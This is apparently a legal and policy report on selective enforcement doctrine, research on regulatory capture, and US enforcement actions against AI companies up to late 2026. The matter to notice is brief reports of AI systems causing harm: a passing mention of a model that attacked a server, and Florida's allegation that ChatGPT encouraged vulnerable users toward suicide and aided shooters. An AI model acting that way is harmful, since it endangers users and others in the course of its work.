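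In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should presume they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute through which people challenge federal agencies in court. All nine justices voted to reverse, and eight adopted this rule. Justice William Rehnquist gave three reasons for it. An agency deciding whether to act has to weigh its chances of winning, its other priorities and its budget, and it is better placed than a court to do so. An agency that declines to act does not use its coercive power on anybody, and a court has something definite to examine only when the agency acts. Finally, a decision not to enforce resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which American law has long left to the executive.

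Congress can displace the presumption by telling an agency when to act. For example, the Court had allowed review under a labour statute that required the Secretary of Labor to investigate complaints about union elections and to sue if he found probable cause. Rehnquist also left open whether courts could review a non-enforcement policy so extreme that the agency abdicates its duties. Justice William Brennan, who joined the opinion, wrote that it also left open refusals that violate constitutional rights or are made in return for a bribe. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* describes non-enforcement as presumptively, not absolutely, unreviewable. Sunstein's (1985) *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* offers several grounds on which judges could still review a failure to enforce.

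Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed only with the result. He would have reviewed the FDA's refusal and upheld it, because the agency had sensibly explained that other problems were more pressing and that the alleged violation affected about 200 people. He objected that the majority's presumption would also protect an agency that falsely claimed limited resources, or whose officials acted out of spite. He quoted Davis, who had asked why judges still refused to review prosecutors for abuse when they had learned to review other officials without taking over their jobs.

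The justification for the rule is still unsettled. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* points out that the Court has called prosecutorial discretion "absolute" and has also called enforcement decisions unsuitable for judicial review. An official who spares a friend has broken no law if her discretion is absolute. But if judges are merely badly placed to supervise it, she has abused her power, and someone other than a judge ought to stop her.

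### Prosecution for a forbidden reason

The Constitution sets a firmer limit when officials choose their targets because of race, religion or the exercise of constitutional rights. The founding case arose from an 1880 San Francisco ordinance that made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of the board of supervisors. About 310 of the city's 320 laundries were wooden, and Chinese subjects ran about 240 of the 320. Yick Wo had run a laundry in the same building for 22 years, and it had passed inspection by the fire wardens and the health officer. The board rejected his application and those of 200 other Chinese launderers, but granted all but one of the applications from people who were not Chinese.

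In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court freed a Chinese laundry owner jailed under a San Francisco ordinance that required permits for laundries in wooden buildings. The city had denied permits to Chinese applicants while granting them to nearly everyone else. The Court held that officials deny people the equal protection of the laws when they apply a fair-looking law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". Because the city offered no reason for the pattern, the justices concluded that the reason was hostility to the applicants' race and nationality. A lower-court judge in a companion case had also observed that enforcing the ordinance this way would drive out small laundries and give a monopoly to large ones with white owners. The Supreme Court decided the case on race, and it has never given small businesses as such the same protection.

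Yick Wo could compare his treatment with that of other applicants unusually easily, because everybody had asked the same board for the same permit and the city admitted the facts. David Wayte, who refused to register for the draft, had a harder time. The government estimated that 674,000 men had failed to register. It pursued only those who had reported themselves or whom others had reported, urged them to register, and dropped the matter if they did. By the time a trial judge considered Wayte's case, it had referred 286 names to the Justice Department and indicted 13 men. Wayte, who had written to the President to announce his refusal, argued that the government was prosecuting its critics.

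In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against David Wayte, who claimed that the government had prosecuted him for not registering for the draft because he had protested registration. The Court held that a defendant must show that a prosecution policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials had a discriminatory purpose. Purpose means that officials chose the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. The government prosecuted only men who reported themselves or whom others reported. It knew that this would mostly catch outspoken objectors, but that knowledge did not prove a discriminatory purpose. The government also had lawful reasons for its policy. Letters like Wayte's identified offenders without a costly search and gave strong evidence that they had refused on purpose, and ignoring known offenders could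 have encouraged others to break the law.

Enforcers often depend on AI companies to disclose their own failures. Under the ruling, an agency that builds its cases from those disclosures, and never looks for companies that kept quiet, has a lawful explanation for charging only those that came forward.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) settled when a defendant may search the prosecutor's files for evidence of discrimination. Christopher Armstrong and others, all black, faced federal crack-cocaine charges in California. They showed that the defendant was black in all 24 similar drug cases that the local federal defender's office had closed in 1991. The trial judge ordered the government to list its cases and explain its criteria, and dismissed the charges when it refused. The justices reversed by eight votes to one. They held that a defendant must produce some evidence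 that officials could have prosecuted similar people of another race, and did not, before seeing the files. The 24 cases did not meet this requirement because they did not show whom the government had chosen not to prosecute.

Rehnquist thought this burden was manageable because the defendants could have looked for people of other races whom California had prosecuted for the same conduct and whom federal officers knew about but had not charged. That may be realistic for drug cases, which leave records in state courts, but a regulator's investigation of a company usually leaves no public record until somebody files a complaint.

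### A class of one

A small company would prefer a legal theory that does not require membership of a protected group, since company size, unlike race, does not define one. Grace Olech's lawsuit against the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, provided such a theory. She and her late husband had asked the village to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement, a strip of land it could use, but the Olechs said it required only 15 feet from other owners. Olech sued, alleging that the village had acted out of spite over an earlier lawsuit. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the appeals court ruled that she could sue over a "spiteful effort to 'get'" someone.

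In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2000) held that Olech had a claim and did not require her to show spite. A person can be a "class of one" if officials intentionally treat her differently from others in the same position and have no rational basis for doing so. Araiza (2013) notes in *Flunking the Class-of-One* that the ruling was short and unanimous, and that the justices seemed to think it uncontroversial. Read broadly, the ruling could allow a constitutional claim over any unexplained parking ticket.

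Eight years later, the Court limited the theory in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture*. Anup Engquist, a state employee who had lost her job, had persuaded a jury that her superiors acted out of malice against her alone. The justices ruled against her, six to three, holding that the class-of-one theory does not apply to public employment. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that some decisions are by nature individual and subjective, such as a police officer's choice of which driver to stop on a road full of speeders. The driver who is stopped cannot claim unequal treatment simply because the others were not, although he could if the officer had picked him for his race. In Olech's case the village had departed from a clear standard of 15 feet, but no such standard governs which speeder an officer stops. Later in 2008, a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on this reasoning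 in *United States v. Moore* to bar class-of-one challenges to prosecutors' charging decisions.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in a case about a regulator that had in fact treated two companies differently. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's competition authority, was investigating cigarette pricing and offered lower fines to companies that admitted a breach. During the negotiations, an official assured one retailer, TM Retail, that it would benefit if other companies later won an appeal. The tobacco company Gallaher settled without that assurance. In 2010 the OFT imposed fines totalling £225 million. Other companies appealed, and a tribunal overturned the decision against them. The OFT then repaid TM Retail but refused to repay Gallaher.

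Gallaher won in the Court of Appeal and lost in the Supreme Court in 2018. Lord Carnwath, who gave the leading judgment, held that English administrative law has no free-standing duty of equal treatment. Judges ask whether the authority acted lawfully and rationally, and inconsistency matters only as evidence that it acted unlawfully or irrationally. The OFT had made a mistake when it gave TM Retail its assurance, and it was rational not to repeat the mistake at public expense.

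Equal treatment carries more weight in EU law, where it is a general principle that binds the Commission. A company can invoke it to argue that the Commission calculated its fine by a harsher method than it used for other members of the same cartel. But the principle yields to legality, so nobody can claim an unlawful advantage because an authority gave it to somebody else. The Court of Justice applied that rule in a staff dispute, *Williams v Court of Auditors* (1985). In *Wood Pulp* (1993), a competition case, it held that a company that broke the rules could not escape a penalty on the ground that another trader had not been fined.

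### A small AI firm's claim

Pellam, a hypothetical company of twelve people, sells a tutoring chatbot. Its advertisements say that independent experts have tested the product for child safety, but one contractor did all the testing in an afternoon. The FTC issues a complaint against Pellam. A much larger rival advertises "rigorous independent testing", and a former employee has told a newspaper that the testing was thin. The FTC has announced nothing about the rival.

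Pellam would first have to show that its rival committed the same offence, and its claim would probably fail there. The two advertisements look alike, but the offence is misleading customers, so Pellam has to prove that the rival's claim was false in a way that mattered to them. A newspaper story is not enough. Universal-Rundle had documents proving its competitors' practice, but lost because they did not prove a violation. The rival's test records are on its own servers, or perhaps in an FTC file that Pellam cannot get without the kind of evidence *Armstrong* requires. The FTC may even be investigating the rival in secret, in which case it has not declined to act.

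Even if the former employee hands over damning records, Pellam must still prove that the FTC acted for a forbidden purpose. If Pellam argues that the FTC prefers small targets, the agency can reply that an official may rationally prefer a case that costs little to bring and has clear evidence. Under *Wayte*, the official's knowledge that small firms would be affected most is not enough. Pellam would have a different claim if it could show that the FTC had charged it for criticising the agency, since retaliation for speech is itself a forbidden purpose. A class-of-one claim would face the same problem as the speeding driver's, because no fixed standard determines which deceptive advertisement the FTC must pursue first.

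Pellam could instead try to force a case against the rival. Under the FTC Act, the Commission issues a complaint only if it judges that a proceeding would serve the public interest. Because this leaves the decision to the Commission, *Chaney* would very likely bar courts from reviewing it. The "arbitrarily destroy" exception is no more promising, because an order to stop making a false claim seldom puts a company out of business, and strong evidence against Pellam is a non-arbitrary reason to choose it.

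A British court would ask whether the regulator had any rational explanation for treating Pellam differently from its rival, and a difference in the strength of the evidence would be enough. An EU court would add that Pellam could not escape enforcement because its rival had, even if the rival had no right to be spared.

None of this turns on Pellam being small. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out would meet the same obstacles in the federal cases.

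### Lawful choices that look unfair

There are good reasons to leave the law as it is. If judges examined selection more freely, any defendant could make its trial about the agency's whole caseload, and the largest companies could best afford to do so. A looser rule might well help Pellam's rival more than Pellam. Judges also see one case at a time, so they are poorly placed to decide how an agency should divide its staff among hundreds. Dropping the complaint, the natural remedy, would leave parents relying on a safety test that never happened and would do nothing about the rival.

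These doctrines, however, put nearly the whole burden of proof on the party with the least access to the evidence. When a claim like Pellam's fails, the court has not found that the FTC chose fairly. Court records are therefore weak evidence on whether enforcement of AI rules is even, because a long run of failed claims would be expected whether or not officials were scrupulous. Pellam's founder knows that her company paid and that a richer one with a similar advertisement did not, but no one is required to explain the difference to her.

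Marshall warned that discretion can be "a veil for laziness, corruption, incompetency, lack of will". He preferred that agencies explain a refusal to act and that judges review the explanation deferentially, as several lower courts had been doing before *Chaney*. That would expose pretexts and bribery without letting judges set enforcement priorities. A drawback he did not dwell on is that the FTC, if it had to explain why it had spared Pellam's rival, might have to reveal an ongoing investigation or publicly suggest that a company had broken the law without giving it a hearing. A second lawyer inside the agency, as Davis had in mind, could review the file without doing either, though Pellam's founder would have to trust that the review had taken place.

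## Regulatory capture and lenient treatment of large firms

Judges seldom examine how an agency picks its cases, so researchers who want to know whether large firms are treated leniently have to compare the cases themselves. Most start from the theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the interests of the industry it oversees over the public's. Capture can occur without bribery or any other lawbreaking by officials.

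George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the modern version of capture theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry can buy. A government can keep new competitors out of a market, fix prices and pay subsidies, and an industry can offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. The public usually loses because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 10 million customers $5 a year each and brings five companies $10 million each. The companies have good reason to hire a lobbyist to defend the rule, but few customers would spend an afternoon fighting it to save $5.

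The economist Sam Peltzman turned this into a formal model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), in which the industry gets less than it wants. Peltzman's politician needs support from customers as well as producers, so she lets prices rise only until a further increase would lose as much support among customers as it gained among producers. She keeps prices below the level a monopolist would choose, because profits peak at that level and a small price cut from there costs the industry very little but still pleases customers.

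Applied to enforcement, the model predicts that officials under industry influence would still bring cases against large firms, especially when the public was watching, but would give them favourable terms. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore weak evidence for or against capture. Researchers have to compare how similar cases ended.

### How influence reaches an enforcer

A company can lobby an agency directly or go through politicians. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) describes how the second route works at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress sets the agency's budget and holds hearings on its work, and committee staff talk informally with its senior officials. EPA staff who hope to work in politics later also have a reason to keep a powerful senator happy. Because of these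 pressures, the agency may treat a company favorably without a senator having to ask.

The prospect of a job in the industry itself could have a similar effect, if officials go easy on companies that might hire them. It could also make officials stricter, since winning hard cases shows employers what they can do. The evidence is mixed. Lambert (2015), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, cites one study that found no link between career prospects in banking and the leniency of state bank supervisors. Another found that financial firms that hired from a regulator were more likely to face action from that regulator.

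Officials also depend on companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. An enforcer has the same difficulty when a laboratory explains why its model attacked a server and only its own engineers can check the explanation.

Litigation costs could deter an agency even if its officials were entirely independent. A company that can fight for six years ties up lawyers who might have finished ten smaller cases, so an agency that wants to protect as many people as possible may reasonably settle on generous terms.

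Officials may also fear damaging a firm that many people rely on. In the fall of 2001, inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly because they did not want to hurt the plant's finances, according to a report by the agency's inspector general described in Sullivan's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Help With the Fine Print*. A few months later, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. If the lid had been sound, the delay would have looked like sensible concern for the region's electricity supply, so this motive is hard to tell from good judgment.

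### What studies of enforcement have found

The most direct comparison of large and small firms concerns broker-dealers, companies that trade securities for clients and on their own account. Gadinis (2012), in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers*, examined the enforcement record of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) up to April 2007. The SEC pursued only the company, and no employees or managers, in 40 per cent of actions involving big firms and 10 per cent of those involving smaller firms.

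Part of this gap may have a legitimate explanation. The owner of a five-person brokerage is often the one who broke the rule, while at a bank with 20,000 staff no one person may be clearly responsible for a failure of supervision. But Gadinis also compared cases with the same violation and similar harm to investors. Big firms and their employees were more likely than small firms and theirs to face the SEC's own administrative proceedings rather than a court, where an injunction more often leads to a ban from the industry. Within administrative cases, they were also less likely to receive a ban. Gadinis finds the lighter treatment of individual employees harder to justify, since a trader's misconduct is no less serious at a large firm.

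*Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (Gadinis, 2009), an earlier version of the study, tested whether big firms' violations differed in kind from those of smaller firms and found no support for that. It found tentative support for the idea that SEC officials favour future employers, because big firms with headquarters in desirable places received lower sanctions. This evidence is indirect, since firms in those places may hire better lawyers.

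Gadinis could compare only firms that the SEC had already charged. Banking data avoid this limit because American supervisors examine every bank regularly, normally every 12 or 18 months. Lambert used data on US commercial and savings banks from 1999 to 2012 and counted severe public actions by the three federal supervisors, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice. The analysis controlled for each bank's financial health using proxies for the six parts of its supervisory rating. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical spread between banks) in lobbying spending was associated with a drop of 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points in the chance of a severe action.

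Lambert (2019) estimated that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to act against banks that lobbied. This is a relative reduction, so if 4 in 100 comparable banks would otherwise have faced an action, about 2 in 100 would face one after lobbying.

Fewer enforcement actions do not in themselves show capture. Lobbying could give supervisors accurate information that a bank is sounder than it looks, in which case they would be right to leave it alone. To separate the two explanations, Lambert looked at how the banks performed. If lobbying conveyed good news, the banks that lobbied should have done better than their peers, but their default risk was 12 per cent higher and their return on assets almost 50 per cent lower, according to Lambert's Cato Institute summary of the same title. Lambert concludes there that capture fits the evidence better, but concedes that honest information may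 also play a part.

Nuclear inspections offer evidence on an earlier stage of enforcement. Gordon and Hafer's *Flexing Muscle* (2005) models a regulator that does not know which companies would fight an adverse decision politically. A company can signal that it would by spending heavily on politics, and the expense makes the signal credible. The regulator then expects a fight and inspects that company less, and the company, knowing this, complies less. Gordon and Hafer tested the model on Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections of 63 privately operated plants and the political spending of their parent companies. They found strong evidence that large donors complied less and received less monitoring.

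Heitz and colleagues provide the most convincing evidence on causation. Companies that donate to politicians differ from companies that do not, so a simple comparison would be weak evidence. The researchers therefore looked at congressional races between 1980 and 2010 won by less than five percentage points, where luck plausibly decided the result. A company that had backed the narrow winner gained a connection in Congress that a backer of the loser did not. For each company, they calculated the share of its candidates in close races who won, then looked at how federal and state authorities enforced the Clean Air Act against it the next year.

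Across 4,805 observations, each covering one company in one year, the EPA investigated better-connected companies about as often as others, but the better-connected companies incurred fewer penalties and paid less. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of a company's candidates who won cut its total penalties by about 4.4 per cent. On the same estimate, a company whose candidates all won would pay roughly 13 per cent less than one whose candidates all lost. The advantage was larger for companies with ties to powerful politicians and for those more important to the politicians they backed, such as large donors and companies headquartered in the politician's state.

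This is close to what Peltzman's model predicts, since the connected companies got a discount but still faced investigation. The effect is also much smaller than Lambert's. One figure measures the size of penalties and the other the chance of a severe action, so averaging them would be meaningless.

Only Gadinis compared large firms with small ones. The other three studies looked at firms that lobby, donate or have connections in Congress. Large firms do more of all three, but a small bank with a good lobbyist might get an advantage that a large company without connections does not.

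The SEC became stricter with large firms following the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* therefore treats the act as a sudden change in policy. The big brokers Gadinis studied may have kept their advantage over small ones through the same period, but scandal and legislation can evidently push an agency to pursue the largest firms.

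### Weighing the objections

Better compliance may well explain some of the gap in penalties between large and small firms in general, but it does not explain these results. Heitz and colleagues found no difference in regulated air emissions between the connected companies and the rest. In the nuclear study the large donors complied less, and in the banking study the lobbying banks took more risks.

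A second doubt is that firms may lobby because they are already in trouble. This would make lobbying look less effective than it is, since the firms that lobby would be those regulators had most reason to punish. Gordon and Hafer found some support for the reverse pattern, in which companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending. If so, politically active firms would be those with the fewest visible problems, which could partly explain their lenient treatment.

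Lambert tried to remove the problem by using the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington and the number of offices it had at the start, which should affect how much it lobbies without otherwise affecting whether supervisors punish it. The number of offices may not meet this condition, because it reflects size, and supervisors may hesitate to act against a big bank whether or not it lobbies. Lambert also repeated the analysis without the large banks. The close elections are a cleaner test, because a company cannot control whether its candidate narrowly wins or loses.

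A fine alone can understate the severity of a settlement, because a company may accept expensive repairs in return for a smaller fine. In the EPA data, the average cost of returning to compliance after a settlement was about $985,000 per company per year, more than the average total penalty of about $777,000, although a few very large cases pull up both averages. Heitz and colleagues counted these compliance costs, as well as the environmental projects that companies can undertake to offset part of a fine. Connected companies spent less on both, so they weren't trading lower fines for costlier remedies. Lambert's data leave out informal agreements between supervisors and banks. If lobbying banks received a private warning where others received a public order, the difference would count as leniency in the study, even if the warning worked just as well.

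Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars and journalists allege capture far too readily. They would require an accuser to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to plausibly cause it. Gadinis's findings fit a shift in policy toward the industry, but a gap in the treatment of big and small firms does not show that the big firms did anything to cause it. Lambert has evidence of lobbying, and of harm to the public in the form of riskier banks, but not of what the lobbyists asked for.

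The environmental study offers strong evidence of cause but weaker evidence of harm to the public interest. Connected companies polluted no more than others, so the public lost some penalty money, some fairness and perhaps some later deterrence, but the air was not measurably dirtier. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where people would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but still worth having. A discount of a few per cent on fines is weak capture at most.

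### Influence over AI rules

Research on regulatory capture in AI has so far dealt mostly with how governments write rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American, and none was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not believe that industry had captured US AI policy, although many worried about industry's influence.

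The experts mostly described influence subtler than money. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, such as steering officials toward some risks and away from others, and 13 named direct advocacy. Ten mentioned industry's hold over academic research, while only four thought donations and gifts were currently important. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than the entry barriers Stigler described. One former congressional staffer, though, suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors would then have to pay to catch up.

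Enforcement came up much less often, probably because no authority was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. One interviewee complained that technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years, citing Facebook's racially targeted housing advertisements. The interviewee blamed enforcers' poor understanding of the technology and lack of capacity to act. That is a serious failure but not capture, because capture requires the industry to have caused it.

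Lobbying has clearly affected the content of AI law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's frontier law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against parts of it. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023 represented industry. This evidence does not show how an attorney general will treat a company that breaks the resulting rules.

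The line between writing rules and enforcing them is less clear in the European Union. The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice lets them show that they comply. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared the Act, the Code and an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines, and coded whom each treats as a legitimate guardian of safety. They conclude that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of regulation, helping to define and carry out the duties that bind them. Because they studied only these texts, their evidence shows how officials describe the companies' role but not whether any company has received lenient treatment.

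Independent experts prepared the Code with nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, civil society groups and member states, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They also sit on a task force on how to apply the Code. The EU's AI Office chairs the task force but has a small technical staff compared with these companies. A provider that doesn't sign must find another way to prove to the Commission that it complies.

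This arrangement could affect enforcement even if no official does anyone a favour. If signatories help decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment, their own practices will tend to pass, while a small provider with an unusual but sound method will have to justify it more. California's law has a related weakness, because companies there write their own safety practices, and a developer that promises little is harder to catch in a violation than one that promises a lot. In both cases, companies influence the standard before enforcement begins, so even an enforcer who applies it evenly could produce a skewed result.

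The broadest claims about AI and capture rest on news coverage. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected themselves and 3 per cent of the 75 from Reuters, so the choice of articles mattered a great deal. Two people read each article independently. Before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

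Birhane and colleagues recorded evasion of the law, which includes plain disregard for existing laws, more often than any other category except efforts to shape public debate. Breaking a law amounts to capture only if the company's influence keeps regulators from responding. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their study is a useful catalogue of tactics to look for, but it cannot support a claim that AI companies of one size get better treatment than those of another.

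### How even enforcement can favour large firms

Large firms can also gain an advantage under a regulator that treats every company alike, because much of the cost of complying with a rule does not depend on a company's size. If audits, a safety team and incident reporting cost $3 million a year, a developer with $20 million in revenue spends 15 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion spends 0.03 per cent. The expense may put the smaller developer out of business.

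Fixed costs can also make the enforcement record look biased. If some small developers don't spend the $3 million to comply and risk getting caught, they will break the rule more often and appear in more cases. Judging by the number of cases, the regulator would seem to be targeting small firms, even though it pursues every violator it finds. Comparing similar violations, as Gadinis did, removes this effect.

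The cost of a good defence is harder to remove. A company facing a $100 million fine gains by spending $5 million on lawyers if they can reduce the fine by a tenth. A company facing a $1 million fine would lose money on the same lawyers even if they got the case dropped. An honest official who listens to both sides will hear better arguments from the larger company and may therefore give it better terms. This could account for some of the leniency that Gadinis found. It cannot easily account for the close-election results, because a narrow win by a company's preferred candidate does not improve its lawyers.

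There is little evidence on how much fixed costs matter in AI. One economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars. That is plausible for frontier developers but not for a start-up building on another company's model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It also expects lawyers, schools, media companies and health care providers to put pressure on an AI regulator, since they all stand to lose from AI. If those groups prevailed, large AI companies could face a hostile regulator.

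Legislators can reduce the fixed-cost problem with tiered rules such as the Illinois audit requirement. For a developer at the requirement's $500 million revenue threshold, a $3 million bill would be 0.6 per cent of revenue. Fines scaled to company size would not help the small developer in the example, because it has broken no rule. Choosing every enforcement case fairly would not help it either, because its complaint is about the cost of compliance.

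## United States enforcement against AI companies

From 2024 to early 2026, US federal regulators punished mostly small firms over AI. Since June 2026, federal and state officials have turned to the largest laboratories, above all OpenAI, but none of those cases had produced a judgment or settlement by early December. The table lists the main public actions by the month in which officials filed or announced them. "Small" is a rough label, since most of these firms don't publish financial accounts.

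| Date | Enforcer | Target | Allegation or subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | SEC | Delphia and Global Predictions (small) | Exaggerated use of AI in investing | Settled for $225,000 and $175,000 |
| June 2024 | FTC | FBA Machine (small) | False promises of income from online shops | Shut down in July 2025 |
| September 2024 | FTC | DoNotPay (small) | Untested "robot lawyer" | Settled for $193,000 |
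| September 2024 | FTC | Ascend Ecom (small) | False promises of income from online shops | Operators banned from the trade in 2025 |
| September 2024 | FTC | Ecommerce Empire Builders (small) | False promises of income from online shops | Owner banned from the trade in May 2025 |
| September 2024 | FTC | Rytr (small) | Tool that wrote fake reviews | Settled, but FTC cancelled the order in December 2025 |
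| August 2025 | FTC | Air AI (small) | False promises about earnings and refunds | Settled in March 2026; $50,000 to pay |
| September 2025 | FTC | Seven chatbot companies (mostly very large) | Study of effects on children | No accusation |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive (very large) | Misleading safety claims, public nuisance | Pending |
| October 2026 | FTC | OpenAI and Anthropic (very large) | Possible consumer-protection violations | Under investigation |
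| October 2026 | Eight states | OpenAI (very large) | Misleading safety claims, harm to minors | Pending |
| November 2026 | California | OpenAI (very large) | Unsafe testing, misleading safety claims | Pending |

### Small firms, 2024 to early 2026

The SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims, a practice often called AI washing, in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had told clients that it used their personal data to improve the AI behind its investment decisions, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. The SEC also found that Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

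Six months later the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases that included DoNotPay's. Three of the other targets sold online shops that would supposedly earn money with the help of AI. According to the FTC, Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to set up a shop, had them spend tens of thousands more on stock, and cost them at least $25 million in total. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged up to $35,000 for a shop, and FBA Machine allegedly cost its customers more than $15.9 million. In all three cases a federal court halted the business and put a receiver in charge before any trial.

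The FTC reports that in May 2025 Ecommerce Empire Builders and its owner accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and agreed to hand over assets for refunds. An August 2025 update to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024) describes a similar ban on Ascend's operators and the permanent closure of FBA Machine.

These outcomes are weak evidence of how officials treat AI developers. The law firm Arnold & Porter judged in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) that four of the five cases, including DoNotPay's, were ordinary deceptive-marketing cases apart from the connection to AI. The FTC has pursued get-rich-quick schemes for decades, and it would probably have pursued these businesses even if they had advertised ordinary software.

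Rytr was the exception, because the FTC accused it mainly of giving other people the means to deceive, and not of misleading its own customers. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a function that turned a few words into a detailed customer review, including particulars the subscriber had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of these reviews. The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the dissenters, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, objected that the agency had not shown that consumers suffered harm. Holyoak warned that the case exposed the makers of neutral tools to liability for their customers' misuse.

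Ferguson later became the FTC's chair, and on 22 December 2025 the Commission set the Rytr order aside. It concluded that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5 and that the order gave consumers no benefit, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. This was the agency's first step under the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, under which it was to review all its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

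Rytr, a small firm, was the only one in the group whose case concerned what its AI tool did rather than what it told its customers, and it ended up with no sanction. The reversal was not selective enforcement if the FTC would apply its new reading of the law to any company on the same facts. But in those fifteen months the people interpreting the statute had changed while the statute had not, so a founder in Rytr's position could reasonably conclude that her liability depended on the last presidential election.

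Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes the resulting policy as a "dual approach" in which the FTC brings fewer cases over what AI products can do but continues to pursue companies that lie about it. The FTC ordered Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, to back up its accuracy claims. It also required accessiBe, which sold software meant to make websites usable by people with disabilities, to pay $1 million.

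Air AI shows that a small firm can also receive a light penalty. The FTC accused it of deceiving entrepreneurs about potential earnings and refunds. According to MLex (2026), the settlement banned it from marketing business opportunities and set a judgment of $18 million, but the operators have to pay only $50,000, less than 0.3 per cent, because they could not afford the rest. DoNotPay, which had made advertising claims it had not tested, paid nearly four times as much. Regulators suspend judgments because they can't collect money a firm doesn't have, so an insolvent firm may pay less for reasons unrelated to influence.

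The FTC rarely brought AI cases against large companies before 2026. In December 2023 the agency barred Rite Aid, a national drugstore chain, from using facial recognition for five years, after alleging that it had used the technology in its stores without reasonable safeguards. The FTC only requested information from the companies behind the best-known chatbots. On 11 September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they tested the safety of companion chatbots and what they did to protect children. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, notes that such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a specific enforcement action.

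Like the 2026 demands, those orders are not a fair comparison with the DoNotPay settlement, because the FTC had not yet identified a violation by any of the seven companies. A study can also lead to a case later.

### The turn to the large laboratories

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers, although the chatbot had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters. It relies on the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance law. It names five OpenAI entities, puts the company's value at more than $850 billion, and asks the court to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Florida is thus pursuing an individual in a case against a large company, whereas Gadinis found that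 the SEC was less likely to name individuals in cases against big brokers than in cases against small ones.

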